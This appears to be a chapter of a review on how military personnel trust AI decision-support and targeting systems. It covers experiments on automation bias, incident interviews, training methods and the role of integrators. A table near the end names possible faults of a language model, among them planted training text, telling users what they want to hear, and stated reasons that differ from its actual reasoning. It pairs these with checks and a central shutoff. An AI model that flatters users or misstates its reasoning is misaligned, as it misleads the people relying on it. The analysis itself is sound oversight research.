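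Chatbots came into wide use between the survey of the public in 2022 and the survey of the cadets in 2025, but Kahn and colleagues give three reasons why the comparison is still fair. Identifying an aircraft by its wings and tail takes no knowledge of technology, so the task was the same in both years. They doubt that the average person's understanding of AI changed much in that time, especially outside the United States. They also see the cadets' training as the most important difference between the groups.

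The first reason is sound as far as the task goes. The second fits badly with their own remark that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher scores. The third assumes what the comparison is supposed to show. A 22-year-old who has caught a chatbot inventing facts may be warier of an algorithm's advice, with or without military training. It would help to repeat the survey now with civilians, preferably Americans, since the comparison group came from nine countries and the model does not adjust for country.

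The result may not hold far beyond West Point either. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, officers later in their careers and other branches of the armed forces.

### Strike approvals in Israel

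Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross used a task closer to real targeting work. They built a detailed replica of an AI system that supports military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their article, *Black Box Warfare*, appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026.

Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In the article's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, the three researchers call the first result strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky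 adds that they found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, which is surprising given press reports that Israeli operators approved targets from a system called Lavender within seconds.

Both conclusions depend on what the terms mean. On the project's web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the team asked whether decision-makers would defer more to intelligence from AI than to traditional human assessments. The decision-makers did not, so in that sense there was no automation bias. But an officer who approved too many bad strikes, whichever source the intelligence came from, would also show no preference for AI. To find automation bias in the stricter sense, researchers have to count how often people approve recommendations they could have seen were wrong.

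A preference for human intelligence likewise counts as aversion only if the machine's intelligence is at least as good. Officers who have worked with analysts for years and have never used the system have some reason to treat the two differently. They can also reasonably give their doubts more weight when many civilians are at risk, since wrongly approving a strike may kill people who should have been safe, while wrongly rejecting one may lose an opportunity. Someone slightly less sure of the machine would then refuse its riskiest recommendations first, without any special dislike of algorithms.

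The effect of extra information is encouraging but ambiguous. A commenter on Schneier's post who had read the article says the second experiment gave participants three pieces of source data for each strike. The abstract concludes that such features reduce aversion and lead to more thoughtful evaluation. But the gap between human and machine would also close if the extra data just reassured people, even about recommendations they should have rejected. Researchers can't use approval rates to tell which explanation is right unless they include some bad recommendations and check whether participants catch them.

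The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. These traits are unrelated to the quality of the intelligence. If the reader's account is accurate, an approval reflects a person's general readiness to strike as well as their trust in the source. Researchers can separate the two when comparing sources by randomly assigning participants to a human or machine source. Without such a comparison, a high approval rate at a headquarters wouldn't prove that its staff trusted the software.

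Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. His main criticism is that legal and ethical scholars often assume people will rubber-stamp whatever a targeting system recommends. The experiment is a good reason to stop assuming this, though it does not show that rubber-stamping never happens.

### Labels that Australian cadets ignored

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether on-screen labels affect a decision to shoot. Their 81 participants were cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to fire.

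Each participant watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past the soldiers. In one series the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels like those of an image detector, and some of these labels were wrong. Participants had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the researchers counted a decision as correct if it complied with the law of war and those orders.

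The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. What the stranger carried often mattered a great deal. In the sharper version of the rifle and camera clips, the published estimates imply that participants made the correct decision about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when it was a camera, so they must often have shot at someone holding a camera. (These percentages are approximate because they treat the model as an ordinary logistic regression and average over the other conditions.) Correct labels could have prevented many of these errors, but the researchers detected no benefit from them.

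Dobos and colleagues had told participants that the labels could be inaccurate, and they suspect that this warning led some people to ignore the labels entirely. They also suggest that people prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information, particularly when the stakes are high. If participants did ignore the labels, they avoided automation bias, but their trust was not calibrated, like that of the operator in the worked example who never follows the detector and gets 80 right when she could get 92.

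With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so it is better evidence that labels have no large influence in this task than that they have none at all. Dobos and colleagues warn that it would be hasty to conclude that such tools will have no effect in battle. They object only to the assumption, shared by enthusiasts and critics, that soldiers will always pay attention to the tools.

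### When people followed random advice

In another experiment, people usually gave in to a machine when it disagreed with them. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to identify targets in a simulated drone campaign. In each round, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking them as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A human-like robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

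The robot's advice was random, though participants didn't know this. The 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers had been right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference, but people who rated it as more intelligent changed their answers more often.

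This was overtrust in the sense that people would have done better to ignore the robot. It wasn't clearly automation bias, because the symbol had gone and they had nothing to check the robot's opinion against. People also deferred selectively. Those who reversed their answers had been less confident to begin with, averaging 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who stuck to their answers despite the robot. People were also more likely to reverse when their first answer had been wrong.

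Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to represent how armed forces identify targets. Analysts can usually look at an image again, so the closest military equivalent may be advice that the recipient cannot check, such as a summary of documents that a commander has no time to read.

### Trained operators on a long shift

The participants in these experiments were new to the task or to the system. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied active-duty US personnel formally trained to find threats on the seabed. The personnel searched realistic sonar images while software highlighted places where an object might be. Like the real version, the software missed some objects and raised some false alarms.

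The personnel stayed awake for more than 24 hours and did four sessions, the first without the software and the other three with it. Smith and colleagues analysed data from 36 people. Detection accuracy stayed stable across the sessions with the software, even as people grew tired. Their trust in the software fell, and their confidence predicted less well whether they were right.

The software behaved the same way throughout, so the decline in trust did not follow a decline in the software's performance. Tiredness may have made trust less calibrated. Alternatively, people may have begun with too much trust and corrected it as they saw more false alarms, which would have made their trust better calibrated. Either explanation is possible because each session added both hours awake and experience with the software. Performance held up while trust dropped, so a commander who looked only at detection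 rates would not have noticed the change.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What participants could check the advice against | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | In easier rounds, a picture and a guide to three features | Changes to a first answer |
| *Black Box Warfare* | More detailed information, for some participants | Approvals of strikes, by source of intelligence |
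| Dobos and colleagues | The video itself | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Their memory of a symbol | Changes to a first answer, and accuracy |
| Smith and colleagues | The sonar image | Detections, confidence and trust |

Whether people could check the machine's advice explains much of the pattern. The Australian cadets could watch the stranger's hands, and the labels made no detectable difference to them. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check against, and most deferred to the robot when it disagreed. The nine-country study found the same tendency within a single experiment, since people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. An operator may therefore resist a bad label on a clear image but accept a bad estimate of enemy intentions, which can't be checked by looking.

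High stakes made people more cautious about killing but did not reliably make them reject the machine's advice. The Israeli personnel were most reluctant to act on the system's intelligence when many civilians were at risk. Holbrook's participants were less likely to change their first answer if it was "civilian" than if it was "enemy". They still changed their answers in most cases where the machine disagreed, even after a reminder that errors could kill children.

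The experiments also use similar names for different measures. A cadet who changes an answer has relied on advice, and an officer who approves fewer strikes from a machine has shown a preference between sources. Surveys record an attitude, which is different from either act. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions, varying the systems' features. The officers expressed more trust in AI that was precise, served non-lethal purposes and left a degree of human control. International oversight also increased their trust, although it doesn't make a particular output more accurate.

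Such answers may not reliably predict how often these officers would accept a bad recommendation. At West Point, cadets and civilians had almost the same average score for trust in AI, but the civilians followed bad advice about twice as often.

### What an experiment without real consequences leaves out

Nobody was in danger in any of these experiments. A West Point cadet who misidentified an aircraft lost nothing, and the bonus was for completing the survey, not for correct answers. This could distort the results in either direction, because people may take less care when nothing is at stake, or more care when they know researchers are watching. Real danger also brings fear and fatigue, which a survey with a median length of 12 minutes can hardly reproduce.

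The West Point error rates may be too low to represent work in a headquarters, because Kahn and colleagues made participants commit to an answer before they saw any advice. In a headquarters, the yellow box is usually there when the analyst first looks at the image, so she has no earlier judgement to defend. The Australian experiment was more realistic in that it put the labels on the video from the start, but it also warned all participants that the labels might be wrong.

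Bad advice was also unusually common at West Point, where about half of the recommendations were wrong. No armed force would keep such a system in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has less reason to examine the next one than a cadet has to examine advice from an unfamiliar system.

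The experiments also tested people individually, whereas staff in a headquarters follow procedures and answer to superiors. If standing orders require staff to accept any output above a certain score, an operator who obeys and passes on an error isn't showing personal bias. Kahn and colleagues attribute such a mistake to the organisation's leaders, and suggest studying it in experiments with whole teams.

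Pace is perhaps the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. The Australian cadets judged 12 clips each and the West Point cadets ten aircraft, so neither experiment could test how carefully someone examines the fiftieth target of the day after weeks of the same work.

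## How trust is gained and lost in daily work

Most of the experiments with cadets and officers measured how people reacted to an adviser that was new to them. In a headquarters, operators may use one system for years, and their trust changes as they learn where it works well and where it makes mistakes. For this reason, Cabiddu, Moi and colleagues (2022), in *Why do users trust algorithms?*, treat initial trust separately from trust over time.

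### From first impressions to routine use

People form an attitude to a system before they see any of its outputs, partly from colleagues and partly from whatever system they used before. Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, collected incidents in which people gained or lost trust in AI. They drew on eight interviews of their own with users in defence, intelligence, aviation and medicine, as well as earlier studies and a public database of AI failures. One interviewee had given up on a new search tool because it interpreted "and", "or" and "not" more loosely than every older system they knew.

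How much a tool's weakness affects trust depends on the situation. One intelligence analyst in the collection came to trust a tool with poor accuracy because the job was to avoid missing threats and there was far too much data to read by hand. A different group lost trust in a prediction tool that performed well with enough data, because no real operation would supply that much.

After that, people learn mostly from use. *SmartBook* (2023) studied software that drafts situation reports, with ten intelligence analysts and two decision-makers from Canadian government boards. Their trust in it grew gradually, much as it would in a human analyst. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a security operations centre, where staff watch computer networks for attacks. Analysts there came to expect an AI assistant to help with routine cases, and when it was down for maintenance, three of them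 asked when it would be back. This is a sign that they relied on it, though possibly just because it saved them time. One of the three still wanted to see how it reached its conclusions before trusting it more.

A failure can undo this trust, and the damage may last longer if nobody can find the cause. A drone pilot told Dorton and Stanley that a team can fix faulty hardware or complain to the manufacturer. But when nobody knows which part of the AI was broken, the pilot said, "trust doesn't come back", even if the system works again.

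Trust should also change when the system does. Drone pilots said they would want to reset their trust after a software update. In another case, people who had not used a system for some time assumed that its developers had fixed the earlier failures. Resetting trust is safer, but operators can do it only if someone tells them about the update.

### Thirty incidents from US intelligence work

*A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022) used real events to study what causes people to gain or lose trust in AI systems. It used the critical incident technique, an interview method that dates from 1954. The interviewer asks about a particular event, or series of events, that made the person trust an AI system more or less, then asks for details. The study collected 30 incidents from people who had worked across the US military and intelligence agencies.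 One participant described two incidents and the others described one each, according to *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022), which re-examines the same incidents for the influence of other people.

Dorton and Stanley print a shortened version of the interview. The questions cover what training the person had, how critical the task was, what happened, whether it was clear why the AI did what it did, and how the person's behaviour changed. The person also rates, out of 10, their trust before the incident, after it and at the time of the interview.

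*Trustable AI*, by Dorton and Harper, gives counts for nine early incidents from naval intelligence. A research team checked each story for about a dozen factors known from earlier work. Across the full study, explainability and the system's performance were the most prominent factors, and most incidents involved at least two. Explainability is how far a user can understand what the system is doing, why and how.

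| Factor | Trust gained (4 incidents) | Trust lost (5 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness for the task | 3 | 3 |
| Reputation among other people | 2 | 0 |
| Errors or false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

One signals intelligence collector gained trust in a system after learning that it was good at pointing out signals a person might have missed, but weak at classifying them. The collector kept using it for the first task and worked around its weakness at the second. Similarly, the operator in the earlier example followed the detector only for objects in clear view. A single rating out of 10 would not show the difference between the two tasks.

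In another case, on an aircraft carrier training off the coast of Virginia, a junior sailor reported a dangerous aircraft or missile to the tactical action officer while the watch supervisor was briefly away. The officer nearly sent the whole crew to battle stations, then realised that the threat could not be there, given the ship's location, the distance and other intelligence. The software labelled each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out, but the sailor did not know this and there was no explanation on the screen.

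That setting may be reasonable for a warning system, but only if users read the label as "not yet ruled out" rather than "probably this". The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section. The section needed nearly half the deployment to win it back with correct calls. The sailor became afraid to make firm reports, and Dorton and Harper point out that the officer might have hesitated over a real threat in the meantime.

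Thirty incidents are enough to show that these things happen but too few to show how common they are. The counts from nine incidents are even weaker evidence. If three of the nine incidents mentioned errors for reasons unrelated to the change in trust, all three would still be among the five losses of trust by chance about 12 per cent of the time.

The method also relies on memory. People tend to remember dramatic events better than slow changes, and someone who knows how an incident ended may recall having had doubts all along. If the full interview asked everyone whether the AI's behaviour was clear, as the shortened one did, it would also have encouraged people to talk about explainability. Interviews about past events can't establish a system's real error rate, so they don't show whether a person's trust became better calibrated or merely rose or fell.

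### Why one visible error can outweigh many successes

Dorton and Harper suggest that people may experience a lack of errors as usefulness or reliability, which would explain why it does not appear in any of the four gains. Some successes are also hard to notice. In one of the 30 incidents, a system monitored for long periods and produced an output only when it found what it was looking for. "We thought it was broken because it never worked," a user said. The system was working, but there had been nothing to find. The user was much less nervous about the silence once indicators showed that the system was operating.

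An operator who gives more weight to an error than to a success may be reasoning well. Suppose she thinks a new detector is equally likely to be good, mislabelling 2 per cent of objects, or poor, mislabelling 20 per cent. The good detector is only slightly more likely to label an object correctly (98 per cent against 80), but the poor one is ten times as likely to label it wrongly. After ten correct labels in a row, she should be about 88 per cent sure that the detector is good. One wrong label should lower her confidence to about 43 per cent, and it would take about eleven more correct labels to restore it.

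But she can recover her trust this way only if she finds out that those eleven labels were correct. If colleagues tell her only about mistakes, her trust will fall with each one and not recover. Hidden errors have the opposite effect. If the detector labels a lorry as a launcher, an analyst accepts the label and nobody checks, the analyst will remember it as a success. Daily experience can therefore produce too little trust in one headquarters and too much in another, even if both use the same detector.

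An error reduces an operator's trust less when she expected it. If she had already read in a test report that the detector mislabels one object in 20, a single wrong label would give her little new information. Some analysts in the naval incidents kept trusting a system after wrong outputs because they understood the algorithm and knew why it had failed. Another user in the study gained confidence because an algorithm "consistently gives results that are imperfect". Even when a system is inaccurate, consistency lets people learn when to discount its results.

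### What experienced staff say they would trust

In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) asked 12 people what would make them trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. The respondents had military backgrounds and command-and-control experience, and worked for Sonalysts, a company that does research for the US Navy and other sponsors. The question was about software that would make decisions and act alongside people, which goes further than decision support.

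Three respondents wanted to understand the software's decision logic, two wanted its data to be transparent, and one wanted to see the raw sensor data. Two wanted the software to signal when a problem was outside its limits, and two mentioned a history of good performance as a reason for trust. Two respondents named actions that seemed erratic or wrong for the situation as a reason for distrust. Surprise, faulty information, bias and acting without human involvement each got one mention.

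Five of the 12 survey respondents said they used no autonomous systems, so many of the answers reflect expectations rather than experience. Understanding a system was important in both the survey and the naval incidents. None of the nine incidents involved predictability, but the survey respondents worried about surprises and erratic behaviour. One participant in the incident study seemed to attribute this difference to submarine warfare, where the information is always ambiguous. People may ask for predictability when they imagine a system and accept less of it in uncertain work, although these samples are too small to settle the point.

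A warning that a problem is outside the system's limits would be especially useful for calibrating trust, because the operator would know when to rely on the system less. This works only if the software can detect such problems.

### Accounts from the Air Force and special operations

In combat, crews may adopt a tool because the alternative is worse. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that "necessity had been the mother of invention" in the campaign against Iran. Conley said a small team saw on the first day that Reaper drones and other aircraft were at risk (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). The team used AI "bots" to downgrade top secret intelligence to secret and send it to cockpits and drone control stations. He said this took two or three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes.

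Conley also said that the command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft over 60 days. Seck reports no figure, and testing the claim would require comparing flights that received the intelligence with similar flights that did not. The time saving is easier to measure, but it doesn't show how often the bots left out or altered something important. Conley described people as supervising the process instead of taking part throughout, so there may be fewer chances to catch such a mistake. Crews' use of the tool doesn't prove that they trust it, because they could reasonably use it anyway if their only alternative was a warning that came half an hour late.

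Crews may need an AI tool but be unable to use it because they lack permission or don't know how. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with several steps. Permission allows an operator to use a tool and doctrine guides when she should, but she can't learn from either how accurate it is. Training can teach her this if it covers the tool's test results and known weaknesses. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, reports that the research organisation RAND wants the service to build AI skills over time through cumulative certificates.

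Officials disagree about where trust should come from. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official, Cropsey, favours narrow uses, because operators then have a good idea of what the results should look like and can second-guess the system. Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, puts more weight on leadership, culture and risk management than on technical transparency alone, according to MeriTalk. Cropsey's approach gives operators a way to find errors, and good leadership could encourage them to report those errors, but it can't replace checking the results.

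Narrow uses may also be hard to reconcile with the pace the Department of the Air Force wants. Its *DAF AI Strategy* calls for an urgent move from "deliberate experimentation" to use across the organisation. In *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026), Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, says that trust is crucial when crews have only seconds to respond. Hiatt has a product to sell, and the short response time is also a reason to establish the product's error rate beforehand.

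These officials and executives speak on behalf of crews, and their statements do not measure crews' trust. Dorton and Stanley's interviews with drone pilots show more directly why people stop using a system. In one case, a faulty hardware configuration exposed a software bug. The software lost its failsafe setting and sent empty commands, the aircraft spiraled, and operations stopped. Another pilot distrusted flight software that crashed the drone whenever anything went wrong, and wanted to be able to keep the drone in the air by radio control. Both pilots had specific reasons that a developer could act on.

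### Exercises in which the system never fails

*Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall expects simulations and exercises to be the key to trust between operators and semi-autonomous combat aircraft. The same idea applies to decision support. Exercises let people learn a system without risking lives, but what happens in them determines whether they build calibrated trust.

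An exercise without failures is weak evidence of reliability. A system that is wrong one time in 20 has about a one-in-five chance of producing 30 outputs without a mistake. The evidence also applies mainly to the conditions of the exercise. One drone pilot told Dorton and Stanley that the team always flew in the same field, and that complete trust would require flights in a desert, at different times of year and in unusual situations.

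Smooth exercises may also make people less careful. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, written by two serving officers and a researcher, describes how drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. It recommends teaching operators about this tendency and the software's limits, introducing AI in phases, and monitoring both the operators and the system. The article also expects early, repeated training to build operators' confidence and trust. More trust is desirable only if that training includes failures, since otherwise it could produce the complacency the article warns about.

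The article's example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight software was not AI, shows what can happen when training omits failures. Boeing programmed the software to make the aircraft handle like an older 737, so pilots did not need extensive retraining. When a sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed. More retraining would have given pilots a chance to experience this failure on the ground.

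Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers advise testing people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. The researchers warn that a good algorithm and brief training are not enough. Their advice is about evaluation and doesn't prove that practising with failures improves later decisions. The National Academies' research agenda, reproduced by McCarthy and colleagues, places training to calibrate people's expectations of autonomous teammates six to ten years ahead, so trainers may have to test their own methods.

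One plausible method is for trainers to mix real mistakes from the system's records with correct outputs, let trainees decide which to accept, and then reveal the answers. Trainees could learn, for example, that the detector often confuses lorries with launchers when they are under trees. That is more specific than a general warning that labels may be wrong, which may have led the Australian cadets to ignore every label.

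Trainers would probably have to add errors to the training exercises. If a detector is wrong 2 per cent of the time, more than a third of trainees who see 50 outputs will see no errors. But a trainee who sees ten errors in 50 outputs may conclude that the detector is wrong one time in five, and then reject good advice at work. Trainers would need to say that they had added errors and give the real error rates for different conditions.

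A trainee who rejects every output will catch every planted error, so trainers should count how often each person accepts correct outputs as well as how often they reject wrong ones, with separate scores for clear and obscured objects. Trainers should also include images in which the detector has missed a launcher, or trainees will learn to check only what is inside the boxes. Some sessions could run with the system switched off. Military users told Dorton and Stanley that they feared losing their skills as machines take over more of the work, and an analyst who can no longer identify a launcher unaided has little chance of noticing when the detector is wrong.

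## Analysts who work between developers and operators

Trainers have to find out what mistakes a detector really makes before they can show them to operators. Operators see some of these mistakes but often can't tell why they happen. Developers can look for the cause, but many have never watched staff use the output. A mediating analyst explains each group to the other.

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) quotes a biographical note in which an anonymous workshop participant, a military intelligence data specialist, describes doing this job. The specialist knows data terms and processes, has experience in operational intelligence, and uses both to "bridge the gap" between industry or research institutions and the field army. The note shows that such jobs exist, but not how common they are.

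### How the role differs from others

Suppose a detector starts to miss launchers after the first snow. Each of the people around it would do something different.

| Role | Main work | Response to the missed launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs and trains the model | Changes the model or its training data |
| Operator | Accepts, rejects or passes on outputs | Searches the images by eye and reports the misses |
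| Liaison officer | Represents one headquarters in another | Tells the other headquarters to expect fewer detections |
| Mediating analyst | Tests the model against the unit's needs and explains each side to the other | Measures how many launchers the detector misses and in which images, warns the operators and sends examples to the developer |
| Other integrators, such as lawyers and project managers | Fit the system into the organisation's rules, procedures and contracts | Change the procedure so that a person searches winter images first |

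A mediating analyst does more than pass on messages, which a liaison officer can do accurately without knowing how the detector works. If an operator says that the AI is useless today, the analyst asks for the images and may find that all the failures come from one satellite that photographs the area at a low angle.

Müller and colleagues note that one person can be a developer, an integrator and a user, though such people are rare and usually very experienced. They also distinguish integrators from traditional systems engineers, who coordinate teams of engineers and have less to do with the officers who will use the result.

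### Turning a need into a task

"Find the launchers in the northern sector" is a clear order to a soldier, but a developer can't train or test a model on it. The analyst has to ask which launchers, in which kind of image, how quickly, and how many false alarms the staff have time to examine. The requirement might then be a detector that finds at least nine in ten launchers in satellite images of winter woodland, with at most 50 false alarms per 1,000 sites. If each false alarm takes two minutes to dismiss, an imagery analyst would spend up to 100 minutes on them for every 1,000 sites. The operators can say whether they have that time, and the developer can say whether such a detector is feasible.

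Another problem is getting tools the data they need. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a planning tool that has to assign a missile to a squadron. The squadron has two suitable aircraft and two free pilots, but unless the tool's data include the pilots' qualifications, someone has to call the squadron to ask whether the pilots may use that missile. Details like these are often in a unit's own spreadsheets and slides, or in somebody's head. Their owners hesitate to share them because other people might misunderstand them or find mistakes. For 20 years the Pentagon has been telling its units to share data, so another order may not be enough. An analyst who understands both the spreadsheet and the tool can tell the owner which columns the tool needs and record what is missing from the data.

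### Testing in local conditions

A developer's test results may not apply where the headquarters is working, for instance if a detector trained on desert images is used in snow. The US Army War College study *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023) recommends that staff keep collecting new examples during operations and retrain the model on them.

Somebody also has to measure how well the model works in the new place, which is difficult when the objects are rare. If the local test images contain ten launchers and the detector finds nine, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). If it finds 90 out of 100, the range narrows to about 82 to 95 per cent. Few headquarters will have pictures of 100 enemy launchers in local snow. Exercises help because the staff know where their own vehicles are, but those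 vehicles may not look like the enemy's.

Pfaff and colleagues propose a control that would make local tests more important. Commanders would set a dial to the amount of risk they accept, and the software would combine that setting with the model's confidence in each detection. If both were low, people would lead every step of the targeting process. If both were high, the software would carry out every step except the last, in which an officer reviews the information and authorises the strike.

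The idea depends on reliable confidence scores, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can report wrong labels with high confidence. If a detector assigns a score of 0.95 to its mistakes in snow, the dial will reduce human involvement in the cases that need it. The local tests therefore have to check the scores as well as the labels.

Operators need the results in a form they can act on. "After snowfall the detector misses about four in ten launchers under trees, so search those images by eye" is more useful to them than "Accuracy falls in winter," which doesn't tell them what to do. The specific version also helps whoever later has to brief a detection to the commander.

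### Carrying corrections back

An operator's correction helps the developer only if it is right and comes with the image and the reason. The analyst collects the corrections, asks a second person to check the doubtful ones and looks for a pattern. The analyst also keeps some of the images out of the training data for testing, because a model scores better on images it has trained on than on new ones. After the developer retrains the model, the analyst repeats the old tests as well, since a detector that improves in snow can get worse in the desert.

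Corrections also overrepresent false alarms, because operators mostly correct boxes they can see. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, the detector flagged 59 sites, 50 of them wrongly, and missed one launcher among the other 941. Someone who checked the unflagged sites in random order would look at about 470 on average before finding it. If nobody does this, the developer receives 50 complaints about false alarms and none about the missed launcher. The natural response is to make the detector flag fewer sites, which would make it miss more launchers. The analyst therefore has to look for misses deliberately, for instance by checking a sample of images without boxes or by hiding vehicles during an exercise.

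### Why integrators go unnoticed

*Integrators at War* (2025), a preprint by Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, discusses integrators in general. It is a conceptual study of the use of AI in decisions to go to war and reports no experiment or survey. Müller and colleagues argue that research and public debate concentrate on developers and users. The summary of NATO's AI strategy, for instance, refers throughout to developing and using AI but mentions integration only in connection with interoperability. Integrators who do their job well attract no attention. When something goes wrong, according to the preprint, people tend to blame either the design or the user.

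Some failures don't fit either description. In the Second World War, Japanese forces kept reusing the codeword AF for Midway. American codebreakers confirmed its meaning by broadcasting a false report that the island was short of water and waiting for "AF" to appear in a Japanese message about the shortage. The encryption of the messaging app Signal worked as designed in 2025, when senior US officials accidentally included a journalist in a chat about an attack in Yemen. An automatic contact suggestion had put the wrong number in one official's phone.

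Integrators would probably have advised the officials against using ordinary phones to plan an attack, but the officials could have ignored them. Müller and colleagues are therefore too confident when they say that well-trained integrators would no doubt have caught the Signal problem.

Their own account of the job gives reasons to expect this. Integrators may keep quiet about risks because the users are often senior people who can overrule them or, if they are outside consultants, dismiss them. Integrators also have to understand two groups who know little about each other. Developers seldom have military or political experience, and senior users seldom have technical training.

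Users may also want something simpler than the developers have built. In a 2003 American experiment with planning software, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the more flexible method. Integrators have only a few powerful users, so they can't easily compare two versions of a screen by giving them to different groups.

### Ten pillars for a language model

Müller and colleagues offer integrators a list of ten "pillars", adapted from guidance two of them wrote for mathematical work in general. They apply it to a hypothetical case in which a government wants an off-the-shelf language model to summarise, translate, analyse and make recommendations that will affect decisions on the use of force.

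| Pillar | Concern about the language model | What an integrator might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initialisation | It may be unsuitable for the purpose | Recommend a purpose-built model, or no change |
| 2. Diversity and perspectives | Its makers may not have adapted it to the country's language and politics | Investigate its origins and tell users about its biases |
| 3. Handling data and development | The training data may contain planted text or fiction | Find out what the data were and whether rules forbid their use |
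| 4. Data manipulation and output inference | Further training can correct only some faults of the core model | Add human checks that are not so awkward that users bypass them |
| 5. Interpretation of the problem and its technical solution | It may tell users what they want to hear | Test its behaviour and try to keep it easy to use |
| 6. Communication and documentation | Users may not know its limits | Log inputs and outputs, record changes and train users |
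| 7. Falsifiability and feedback loops | Nobody may be able to show that its advice was wrong | Require reasons with facts that people can check |
| 8. Explainability and safe AI | Its stated reasons may differ from how it reached the answer | Compare the two and check outputs with separate software |
| 9. Technical artefacts and processes have politics | It may favour the interests of its maker or its maker's country | Check who owns and influences it |
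| 10. Emergency response strategies | It may fail, or someone may hack it | Provide a central way to shut it off and require several independent human checks before an attack |

The list is useful mainly because it starts before anyone has bought the model and continues after staff have begun to use it. Some entries are hard to carry out. Comparing a model's stated reasons with its internal processing, for example, is a research problem that an integrator in a headquarters can't be expected to solve. Müller and colleagues also overstate the sixth concern when they say that off-the-shelf models come with practically no documentation. Leading developers publish long reports on their models, though an integrator would still have to test the model on the headquarters' own work.

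Much of this applies to an operations floor, but measurement is easier there. Staff can sometimes establish that a "launcher" the system detected was a lorry, whereas nobody can find out what would have happened if a country had not gone to war. A headquarters also deals with many detections, so an analyst can work out error rates, and Maven has enough users for developers to compare two versions of a screen. A chatbot's forecast of an enemy commander's actions is closer to the case Müller and colleagues have in mind, because even after the event it may be unclear whether the forecast was reasonable.

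The problem of power is almost the same in the military, since rank makes power explicit. The first pillar may be harder to apply, because someone more senior has usually decided to use a system by the time it reaches a headquarters. An analyst can at best argue that the system is wrong for a particular task.

### The 18th Airborne Corps and its software developers

During an early exercise with Maven in 2020, the corps' commander, Lieutenant General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, asked, "How do I trust this system?" Pfaff and colleagues, who observed the corps' exercises for two years, took that question as their starting point. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps worked with developers. Probasco and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched a development exercise in June 2023.

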